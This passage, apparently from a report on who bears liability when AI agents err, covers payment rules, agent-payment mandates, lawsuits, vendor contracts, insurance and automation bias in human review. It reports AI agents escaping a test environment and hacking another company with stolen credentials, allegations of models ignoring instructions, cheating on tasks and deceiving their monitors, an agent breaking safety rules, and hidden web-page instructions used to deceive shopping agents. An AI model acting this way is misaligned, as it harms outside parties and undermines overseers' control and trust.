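| US credit cards (Truth in Lending Act) | $50 | The same limit, but a company with ten or more employee cards can agree to a different one |
| US debit cards (Electronic Fund Transfer Act) | $50 if she reports a lost card within two business days of learning of it, or $500 if she reports it later; no limit on some losses if she leaves them unreported for 60 days after a statement | Not covered |
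| UK (Payment Services Regulations 2017) | £35, unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence | All but the smallest can agree to give up the limit |
| EU (second Payment Services Directive) | €50, with similar exceptions | Can agree to give up the limit, though some countries protect the smallest |

These limits apply only to unauthorised payments, and a payment by the customer's own agent may not count as one. Under the official commentary on the American debit-card rules, a customer who gives her card to a relative or colleague is fully liable if that person spends more than she allowed, until she tells the bank that the person may no longer use the card. The commentary is about people, but a bank could easily argue that the same rule covers an AI agent with a saved card. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* makes the same comparison and reports that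 banks treat a wrong purchase by an authorised agent as the customer's responsibility. The journalist whose agent bought eggs when he had only asked it to find some might therefore have had no claim against his bank.

In the UK and the EU, who bears the loss depends on whether the customer consented to the payment in the form she had agreed with her bank. A record that someone used her card details doesn't necessarily prove that she consented. This helps a customer whose AI agent bought something without asking. But if she gave the agent her banking passwords, the bank may argue that she was grossly negligent.

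It is also unclear who pays when a fraudster deceives the agent, for example with instructions hidden in a web page. Since October 2024, British payment firms have generally had to reimburse consumers up to £85,000 when fraudsters trick them into making bank transfers. That scheme doesn't cover card payments, and its rules are written for cases where the fraudster deceived a person.

### The wrong sofa

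If the agent orders a sofa that is too wide, the shopper can't rely on the rules about card disputes either, because they mostly cover merchants who misdescribe goods or fail to deliver them as agreed. An American credit-card holder can dispute a charge for goods that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. In the UK, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes the credit-card company liable alongside the merchant for misrepresentation or breach of contract, for items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000. In this case, the retailer described the sofa accurately and delivered what the agent ordered.

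In the UK and the EU, a customer who approved a card payment without knowing the exact amount can sometimes get a refund if the amount was more than she could reasonably have expected. This might help if her AI agent spent £900 when she usually spends £90, but not if it spent a normal amount on the wrong thing.

Her best protection is the right of consumers in the UK and the EU to cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. She would get her £900 back, though she might have to pay to return the sofa. The right doesn't cover goods made to order or hotel bookings for particular dates, and American federal law has no general equivalent for online purchases.

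Companies don't have this right, and section 75 rarely covers them. If a hotel chain's purchasing agent orders 40 sofas that are too wide, the chain depends on the seller's returns policy.

The furniture retailer is in a similar position when its assistant sends late refunds by mistake. The bank has followed valid instructions, so the retailer has to recover the money from its customers. English law generally lets someone who paid by mistake reclaim the money, unless the recipient has since spent it in good faith and making them repay it would be unfair. But if the assistant had already made a binding promise to refund the £900, the retailer owed that money and can't reclaim it.

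### What a signed mandate proves

Many disputes about a wrong purchase will depend on what the user told the agent to do. A *mandate* is a record of what a user authorised an AI agent to buy or do, and within what limits. In September 2025 Google announced an open standard for these records, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained* reports that AP2 had more than 60 launch partners, including Mastercard, PayPal and American Express.

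Mandates rely on digital signatures. The user's device holds a secret key, which it uses to calculate a code from the text of the mandate. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code was made with that secret key and that not a single character of the text has changed since.

Vellum's *Google's AP2* explains how this works when the user is present to approve the purchase:

1. The agent puts together an order with the merchant.
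2. The merchant signs the order, which commits it to supplying those items at that price.
3. The agent shows the signed order to the user.
4. If she approves, her device signs one mandate for the merchant, covering the order, and another for the payment network, covering the payment.
5. The payment goes through, and the signed records are available as evidence if there is a dispute.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls the two records the Checkout Mandate and the Payment Mandate, and adds a receipt for each. Each mandate can be closed or open. A closed mandate covers one specific order, while an open one sets limits in advance so that the agent can buy when the user is away.

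With a closed mandate, the retailer can prove that the shopper's device approved this sofa at £900, and the shopper can prove that the retailer agreed to the price. With an open mandate for "a grey sofa under £1,000", either of them can prove that the order was within her limits. The signatures don't show that she read the order carefully, that the agent compared other sofas, or that it understood what she needed.

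A more detailed mandate would be stronger evidence of what the shopper authorised. If it says "no wider than 180 cm" and the agent orders a 220 cm sofa, the records show that the agent exceeded her instructions. The payment then looks much more like an unauthorised one, and software could have rejected the order before charging her card. If she never mentioned the width, her signature on the mandate doesn't help her show that the agent ordered the wrong sofa.

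According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, the protocol's specification also includes an illustrative table on liability that distinguishes wrong choices the user approved from those she did not. Under the specification, whoever decides the dispute, such as a card network, is expected to place liability on a real person or company. Liability can also fall on an AI agent that made an important decision wrongly, which in practice would have to mean the company behind the agent.

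### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI is more cautious and asks the user to approve every purchase. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (13 November 2026) describes the product as the first wallet that lets agents pay without access to the user's card details and requires a security check each time. It is initially available to American ChatGPT Pro subscribers through OpenAI's personal agents, called dots.

The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, she reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa*, 2026). Her approval creates a record of what she authorised. The card network then issues a payment token, a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the merchant receives the real one.

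Because the user has seen and approved the order, it is harder for her to complain afterwards. But an order can have the right items, total and card and still be wrong in another way, such as a delivery date after she has moved house. OpenAI says that users keep their card's existing protections for eligible disputes with merchants. Those protections help much less if the sofa was a poor choice than if it arrives broken.

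The approval step may not last. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that OpenAI expects users to be able to delegate purchases over time.

### Who should pay for bad judgement?

Wagman (2026) argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that the practice of users approving each purchase shouldn't last, because an agent that needs this approval is only "a faster checkout button". But once users approve an instruction and leave the purchases to the agent, nobody confirms at the moment of payment that the purchase is what the user wants.

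Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of Integria AI, gives the example of an AI agent booking a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that leaves out checked bags. The user authorised every payment and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered, but Wagman argues that authorising an agent to spend money does not authorise it to exercise judgement.

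Wagman wants mandates to record the user's priorities and when the agent has to ask, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". Wagman also proposes a liability rule settled in advance, which might place the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. The card industry did something similar when it introduced chip cards. Whichever party had not adopted them had to bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave it a strong reason to upgrade.

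The cheapest-prevention rule gives sensible answers when a shopper's agent buys a sofa that doesn't fit. If she asked only for "a sofa for a small room", she should bear the loss, because she could easily have supplied the width. If she supplied it and the agent ignored it, the agent's provider should pay, because it could have added a check. If the retailer listed the wrong width, the retailer should pay. The difficulty is finding out which of these happened. Checking whether a shop had a chip reader is easy, but working out why an agent chose a particular sofa could cost more than the sofa.

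Wagman's last proposal is a duty of loyalty, with enforceable standards on whose interests an AI agent serves and how its provider discloses paid influence. OpenAI is not taking a cut of Wallet purchases at launch, but a platform that later earned money from merchants would have a conflict of interest hidden from its users. Under common law, a human agent who takes a secret commission breaches a duty to the principal. Software owes no such duty, so the law would have to place it on the provider.

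The opposing view is that existing contract and card rules are enough. *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law, according to which American courts already have to attribute software's transactions to a user, developer, platform or other legal person. The shopper chose the agent and set its budget, so she can reasonably bear the loss at first. She can then return the sofa or claim against the agent's provider under her contract with it. Card issuers can also compete to offer more protection. Kiplinger reports that American Express is currently the only credit-card provider to cover incorrect purchases by AI. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, also thinks it is too early for new laws.

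Wagman's claim that no rule currently decides who bears the loss is therefore a little too strong. Existing rules fairly clearly put the loss on an American consumer rather than her bank. It is much less clear whether she can recover the money from the agent's provider, which wrote the contract and holds the records of how the agent made its choice, and few people would sue over £900.

The case for a new liability rule is strongest for purchases that nobody can reverse, such as the non-refundable flights. A European shopper with the wrong sofa can usually send it back. But the right to return it won't protect her from a disloyal agent. If her agent picked a sofa that cost £50 more than an equally good one because the retailer paid a commission, she would have no reason to return it.

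### Damage to outsiders

An outsider harmed by an organisation's agent has no contract with that organisation and no card payment to dispute, so the usual claim is negligence. As in a claim over a wrong answer, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant was careless, and that the carelessness caused a kind of damage the law compensates.

The harm must also have been foreseeable, which is easier to show now that so many incidents are public. Proving the right kind of damage can be harder. English courts, and many American ones, seldom award compensation for carelessness that causes financial loss without injury to a person or damage to property. If an agent takes a cloud service offline, a shop that loses a morning's sales may have no claim against the agent's deployer, although it may have one under its own contract with the cloud company. The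 gym member who lost a place on a waiting list has probably not suffered a loss that a court would value in money.

### Why hacking laws are a poor fit

An AI agent can break into a system as a hacker does, but hacking laws generally depend on what a person intended. For a typical civil claim under the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the defendant must have intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or gone beyond authorised access, and obtained information. The claimant must also have lost at least $5,000 within a year. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee in autumn 2026 that civil and criminal hacking laws are poorly equipped to extend liability to the acts of AI agents. Ohm attributed this to the laws' wording, and did not regard agents as independent of their creators.

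An employee who tells an agent to break into a competitor's database has the necessary intent, and the agent is just a tool. But if a developer tells an agent to solve a security exercise in a closed test environment, and the agent escapes and breaks into a real company, the developer did not intend that access. The agent's own aims don't count, because the law applies to people and organisations. A developer who knew that an escape was likely may have been reckless, which is not the same as intending the access.

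British law has a similar difficulty. The basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to gain access and knowledge that the access is unauthorised. A more serious offence covers people who are reckless about impairing a computer, but they must still know that their act is unauthorised.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). California alleges that 700 agents carried out 17,600 actions over two and a half days, PYMNTS reports in *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026).

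California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. The claims Boone describes avoid the problem of proving that OpenAI intended to break into Hugging Face:

- *Public nuisance.* Bonta alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.
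- *Deception.* He alleges that OpenAI made misleading promises about safety and security while its models ignored instructions, cheated on tasks and tried to deceive the systems monitoring them.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from those he considers dangerous, and pay civil penalties. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports since the incident, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals.

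No court has yet tested the allegations. The nuisance claim has some support in California, where an appeal court in 2017 upheld much of a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes even though they knew it was dangerous. But that case concerned a hazard in many houses, while the known intrusion here was into one company. OpenAI's point about other laboratories is a weak answer to the nuisance claim, because a danger the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee.

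Even if California wins, civil penalties would not reimburse Hugging Face. To recover what it spent responding to the intrusion, Hugging Face would have to settle with OpenAI or bring its own claim. If it sued, it might have to persuade a court that the cost of investigating and repairing its systems is more than purely financial loss.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Website owners can also object to agents that do exactly what their users asked. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon using the customer's account. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store. It also objected that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent. Identification would have let Amazon block it.

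Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. A district court ordered Perplexity to stop in March 2026, but on 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, set that order aside. Smith (2026) wrote for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that it was the customer who accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, so the court resolved any ambiguity in favour of the defendant. It also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

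The court did not consider whether Perplexity could be liable for a tort such as negligence, and it left open whether a company with more control over its agent might itself be accessing the site. The decision has limited relevance to the intrusion at Hugging Face, where the developer was running the agents itself and no customer had asked them to go there.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon has since filed an amended complaint. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), it alleges that Perplexity's own servers contradicted something the company had told the appeal court. New evidence about how Perplexity controls the assistant could matter a great deal, because the August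 decision depended on the facts then before the court.

The appeal court pointed out that Amazon can still restrict agents through the terms its customers accept, and Amazon has also blocked Meta's Muse from its store. A customer who sends an agent into a shop that forbids agents may herself be breaking the shop's terms. The shop could then cancel an order or close her account, even if the agent bought exactly what she wanted.

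## Can an organisation pass the blame to the AI, its vendor or an insurer?

When an AI system causes a loss, the organisation that deployed it may argue that the system acted on its own, or it may claim against the vendor or on an insurance policy. The argument almost never works, and the claims often recover only part of the money.

### "The AI did it"

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law's starting date is 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*.

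The ban was mostly a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which the defence had succeeded, and the only attempt it cited was Air Canada's failed argument about its chatbot. The Organization for Social Media Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, did not want to wait decades for lawsuits to settle the question.

Two business groups, Technet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the ban too broadly and refuse to hear any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Legislators amended the bill in September 2025 to address this. Defendants can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, and offer evidence that another person or company was at fault.

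The furniture retailer therefore couldn't defend itself in a Californian court by arguing that its assistant issued the late refunds on its own. It could use much of the same evidence to argue that the refunds were unforeseeable, or it could blame the vendor. Blaming the vendor may not reduce what the retailer has to pay at first. When several wrongdoers cause one injury through negligence, California generally lets the victim collect all her financial losses from any one of them, and they then divide the cost among themselves.

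The law also doesn't create any new liability. A claimant still has to prove every element of her case, including carelessness if she sues for negligence. English law probably gives the same result without a special statute, since the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks an AI system cannot itself incur liability.

### The Federal Trade Commission

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, also rejects the idea of AI agents as independent actors. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. Ferguson argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that when companies had claimed a system slipped out of control, the audit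 trails showed that it had followed its instructions.

That isn't true of every incident, since the agent at PocketOS broke written safety rules. But Brinsa points out that it used only the access available to it, which people had supplied. This is a better reason for holding an organisation responsible, because it applies even when the agent disobeys.

Ferguson's remarks suggest which cases the FTC might bring under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The remarks are not law, and customers can't sue under Section 5 themselves.

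Exactly two years earlier, Ferguson had taken a narrow view of when an AI vendor is responsible for what its customers do. Rytr sold a writing tool that could generate product reviews, and the FTC accused it of giving businesses the means to deceive consumers. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the complaint did not identify any published review written with the tool, and that people could also use it to draft honest reviews. In his view, the supplier of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025.

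In September 2026 the agency began investigating developers of AI agents. According to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), it planned to demand information and compel testimony from executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a research group that tests AI models. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the investigation reportedly covers safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents got out of their test environments.

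The investigation is compatible with the Rytr dissent. Rytr's customers chose what to do with its tool, whereas OpenAI was running its own agents when they broke into Hugging Face. A vendor that supplies a returns assistant to a furniture retailer is between the two, because it doesn't run the shop but its product writes the false statements. Under Ferguson's 2024 test, the vendor's position would get much worse once it had received complaints that the assistant was inventing refund terms.

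### What vendors' contracts cover

A deployer that blames its vendor has to start with their contract. The standard terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, which also sells language models to businesses, all limit how much a customer can recover to about what it paid in the previous 12 months. ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap* describes Anthropic's limit and counts similar clauses at 285 of the 352 platforms the site tracks. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* gives OpenAI's. (A language model wrote that summary and no person read it, so a deployer should check the contract.)

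The limit depends on the fee, which may be unrelated to the possible damage. A retailer that pays £500 a month for an assistant could recover at most £6,000, even if the assistant can refund any order.

The terms also exclude some losses. Excerpts on ConductAtlas show that Anthropic excludes indirect losses, including lost profits, business and contracts, and that Cohere has a similar exclusion. If the retailer has to switch off its assistant for a week, it probably can't recover the lost sales from the vendor. Mistaken refunds are harder to classify, but the vendor would have good reason to call them indirect too.

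Vendors offer more protection against intellectual property claims. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover someone's costs when an outsider sues them. ConductAtlas' *IP Indemnification by Anthropic* describes Anthropic's promise to defend business customers against intellectual property lawsuits over authorised use of its models or their output. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contain a similar promise for customers who build on its models, unless the customer or its users knew, or should have known, of the problem. These indemnities would help a retailer whose assistant copied a rival's product descriptions, but not one whose assistant invented a returns policy.

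The deployer has to show that the vendor broke the contract before any limit matters, and a wrong answer may not be enough to show that. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from software companies that build on Anthropic's models. Under it, their customers also agree to Anthropic's terms and acknowledge that they should not rely on factual statements in the output without checking them. A retailer that buys its assistant from such a company may have accepted this warning, even though the retailer's own customers never saw it.

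Updates are another difficulty. Under a 2025 copy of its services agreement, OpenAI must notify customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do. An update that makes a model slightly worse at reading dates might not require notice, even if it is expensive for a shop with a 30-day limit.

Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms. English courts can refuse to enforce unreasonable limits in a company's standard terms, although another country's law may govern the contract. OpenAI's terms send disputes to private arbitration, so other deployers may never learn how an arbitrator interpreted the terms.

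### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

A contract between vendor and deployer doesn't bind the people their product injures. In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive lets some of those people claim compensation without proving carelessness. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

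A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the manufacturer presented the product, how people will foreseeably use it, and how any ability to keep learning after release affects it. A vendor remains responsible for defects caused by updates it controls.

Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for certain kinds of damage:

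- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used exclusively for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for professional purposes.

If an agent erased someone's family photographs, the cost of recovering them could count as damage. A claim by PocketOS would fail, both because it is a company and because it lost business data. The directive does not cover the sofa customer's £900 either, because purely financial loss is not one of the kinds of damage it lists. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made it easier to prove fault in negligence claims. Liability for most commercial losses therefore still depends on contracts and each country's law.

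Courts have yet to decide whether the directive covers dangerous advice from a chatbot. Its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A court could treat a chatbot that gave the same advice as supplying information, like the newspaper, or as malfunctioning software. The second view seems stronger when the vendor sells the system as a source of health advice.

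For claims that do qualify, the directive makes it easier to sue a vendor. A court can order the vendor to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The vendor can't exclude this liability in its terms or pay the claimant less because the deployer was also at fault. A deployer that puts its own brand on the product may be liable too, because it can count as the manufacturer.

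### Mobley v. Workday

American discrimination law gives outsiders another way to sue the vendor. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used it and got none of them. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday in a federal court in California in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

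Workday argued that it was not Mobley's prospective employer and that its customers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 the court let the main discrimination claims continue. The court reasoned that the federal statutes cover an employer's agents, and that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. It contrasted this with supplying software that only applies criteria the employer has set, such as a spreadsheet that sorts applicants.

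The agent in this argument is Workday, a company, so the court did not have to treat software as a legal agent. In May 2025 the court also gave preliminary approval for Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Workday had told the court that its software was involved in 1.1 billion rejections during the relevant period. The court did not decide in either ruling whether Workday had discriminated against anyone.

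This does little to help an employer escape blame, since the employer can remain liable alongside its agent. The reasoning depends on the wording of discrimination statutes, so it is also hard to extend to a retailer's refunds. But it does make delegation risky for vendors, because the more of a customer's decision a product takes over, the harder it is for the vendor to claim that it just supplies tools.

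### Insurance

Before 2026, many business insurance policies did not mention AI. A policy that covers an injury or a professional mistake may also cover one that involves AI, even if it doesn't mention AI. Insurers call this *silent cover*, and some have begun to remove it.

Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone, damages property or commits certain other wrongs, such as defamation. The broadest exclusion removes all of this cover for harm arising from generative AI. A narrower one removes only the cover for those other wrongs. Each insurer decides whether to add an exclusion, so two shops with the same AI assistant may have different cover.

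The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. A consultancy whose policy has this exclusion could lose its cover for a negligent report because a junior employee used a chatbot to tidy the references.

General liability insurance would seldom have helped the furniture retailer anyway. A promised refund is an ordinary debt, and a mistaken refund is a loss of the retailer's own money, so neither involves injury or property damage. Some crime and cyber insurance policies cover payments a company makes because of fraud, but an assistant's misreading of a date is not fraud.

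New policies cover some of these losses. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched one through Lloyd's of London that covers companies when their AI tools perform badly. Armilla gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. A policy that works this way may never pay out for an assistant that has always been 85% accurate, however much its mistakes cost. The reinsurer Munich Re sells cover to AI vendors that guarantee their products' performance, which lets a vendor promise compensation above the fees it charges. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, tests AI agents against its own standard and arranges insurance for those that pass.

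Insurers have a particular reason to be careful with AI, because customers that share a model can all suffer a loss at once. Suppose 1,000 retailers each have a 1% chance of losing £40,000 this year. Their insurer would pay £400,000 on average, but if the whole risk comes from one update that would break every retailer's AI assistant, the insurer has a 1% chance of paying £40 million. Selling more policies does not reduce that risk if the new customers use the same model.

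### Deployer or vendor?

The best argument for leaving the loss with the deployer is that it chose what the assistant could access. It knows that its returns limit is 30 days and that a normal refund is £900, while the vendor may serve thousands of businesses with different rules. The deployer can add a payment limit or withhold an access key without waiting for a better model. If someone else always paid for the loss, the deployer would have less reason to take these precautions.

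But the vendor can fix the model for everyone. It sees failures at many customers, and it has test results and training records that deployers don't. In Brinsa's example, both companies contribute to a failure. A user asks for a draft reply to a complaint. The deployer has connected the system to customer records and outgoing email, and the application's developer has set it to send messages without confirmation. If the system emails private information to the wrong person, the user's request explains very little of what happened.

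Wagman suggested a rule for shopping agents under which the company that can prevent a loss most cheaply pays for it, which would sometimes be the vendor and sometimes the deployer. Suppose a fault in a model would cost each of 1,000 retailers £10,000, and the vendor could remove it for £1 million. No retailer would spend that much to save £10,000, but a vendor facing the whole £10 million loss would. If each retailer could prevent the loss with a refund limit that costs £200 to set up, the retailers could prevent it more cheaply than the vendor, for £200,000 in total. A fair rule would place losses from careless permissions on deployers and losses from faults they could not detect or contain on vendors. Standard limits on liability prevent this because they apply to both kinds of loss.

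American politicians disagree about whether this needs new law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that safety depends on creators being "liable for what they build and generate". Bessent thinks existing law can make them liable. So does Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it brought the Rytr case, according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products,'* (2026). The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a person, "and yet no one could be liable". California's ban on the autonomy defence doesn't fill that gap, because banning a defence matters only when some other law makes the defendant liable.

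Two proposals in Congress would go further. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make both operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. Stanciuc also reports a draft from Representative Lori Trahan that would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Trahan's approach would spare victims the difficult job of proving what a developer did wrong. But it could also make the developer pay when a deployer had left a payment key in a folder the agent could search, unless the developer could recover the money from the deployer.

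### Who pays for 100 late refunds?

Suppose the furniture retailer's assistant promises and pays 100 late refunds of £900 each, a total of £90,000. The customers return their sofas, which the retailer resells for £500 each, so it loses £40,000. It also loses £10,000 in profit while the assistant is offline, which brings its total loss to £50,000. The assistant made binding promises before it paid, so the retailer can't reclaim the money from its customers.

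The retailer has paid the vendor £6,000 over the past year. Suppose it can prove that a faulty update broke a date check the vendor had promised, and that the refunds count as a direct loss. The retailer also has a specialist AI policy that covers mistaken payments but not lost profit, and it must pay the first £10,000 of a claim itself (the excess).

| Who might pay | Amount | Why |
|---|---|---|
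| The AI system | £0 | It has no money and no legal liability |
| The vendor | £6,000 | The contract excludes lost profit and limits the rest to a year's fees |
| The general liability insurer | £0 | Nobody suffered an injury or damage to property |
| The specialist AI insurer | £24,000 | £40,000, less the vendor's £6,000 and the £10,000 excess |
| The retailer | £20,000 | The lost profit and the excess |

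Without the specialist policy, the retailer would bear £44,000. If it also couldn't prove that the vendor had broken the contract, it would bear all £50,000.

An insurer that pays a claim can usually try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, but it has only the rights its customer had. Here the vendor has already paid its £6,000 limit, so the insurer can't recover the £24,000 it paid from the vendor. The insurer can raise the retailer's premium next year, or refuse to renew the policy until the retailer's payment system rejects refunds after day 30.

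## How well do human reviewers catch AI errors?

The furniture retailer could ask a clerk to approve each refund the assistant prepares, instead of having its payment system reject every late one. A clerk can handle cases that a fixed rule gets wrong, such as a customer whose sofa arrived three weeks after she ordered it. But the clerk protects the retailer only if they notice the refunds that shouldn't go out, and people are often bad at this kind of checking.

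### Why reviewers miss errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* links it to people's preference for mental shortcuts. It describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they thought well of AI. Many approval screens also make rejecting a suggestion harder than approving it. For example, approving a refund takes one click, while rejecting it means looking up the order and writing to a disappointed customer.

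Some reviewers have too little time. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief containing legal authorities invented by AI. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local lawyer on the case, said he received the brief at the last minute, but he accepted responsibility for its errors.

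AI errors can also look like good work. A tired employee's mistakes often come with other signs of carelessness, but a language model can write an invented reference as neatly as a real one. In a survey by Mittal and colleagues, agent users tended to rate severe failures as harder to notice.

Reliable systems are also difficult to check because their errors are rare. If one refund in 200 is wrong, a clerk who approves every refund unread is right 199 times out of 200, and may not realise that she has stopped checking. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the better an automated system performs, the less prepared people are to take over from it.

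Even an attentive clerk needs the relevant facts and the power to say no. If her screen shows a name and "£900" but no order date, she can't tell whether the refund is late. If the screen shows the date but her manager judges her by how fast she clears the queue, she has a reason not to check it.

### Green's objection

Governments required people to oversee algorithms well before language models became common. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people could not reliably do what the policies asked of them. He also thought the policies did harm by making it easier to justify using faulty algorithms and to blame front-line staff for the algorithms' failures. Green wanted agencies to show that using an algorithm was appropriate and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight would work.

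That second demand is reasonable for companies too. A retailer would test a fraud filter before relying on it, but may add a human approval step without finding out which errors its clerks catch. Green's pessimism is harder to apply to every kind of review. Much of the research he drew on concerned predictions that nobody could check at the time, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, whereas a clerk can look up a fact such as an order date.

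### What experiments have found

People can be good at rejecting wrong advice when the task is easy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public on an identification task in which an AI system sometimes gave wrong advice. When the advice was wrong on an easy example, members of the public had an estimated 18.2% chance of following it, compared with 8.3% for cadets. Participants' background in AI and their scores in practice rounds made no clear difference.

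An organisation that adopted the AI's answers automatically would have got all of these examples wrong. The public rejected about 82% of the wrong answers and the cadets about 92%. The comparison leaves out examples where the AI was right, so it can't show how often people rejected good advice. It also doesn't show that military training made the cadets better reviewers, because they may have differed from the public in other ways.

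Experts did less well on a harder task. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. The researchers classed each answer as above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, the expert switched to the AI's side of that threshold. The switch corrected an error 29 times and made a correct answer wrong 38 times, so on this measure the experts would have done slightly better to keep their first answers.

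The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560 cases). But the 560 include cases where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate when the AI was wrong must be higher. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate, but it made the resulting errors larger. These experts recorded their own view before seeing the AI's, a precaution that most people approving refunds never take.

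Hiding the AI's answers when they are likely to be wrong can help. This is called *selective prediction*, and it leaves those cases to the person. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), an experiment with clinicians, found that it reduced the harm from automation bias but led clinicians to miss more of the conditions they were looking for. Perhaps some took a withheld answer as a sign that nothing was wrong. Staff at a retailer that highlights only suspicious refunds could likewise miss bad refunds that aren't highlighted.

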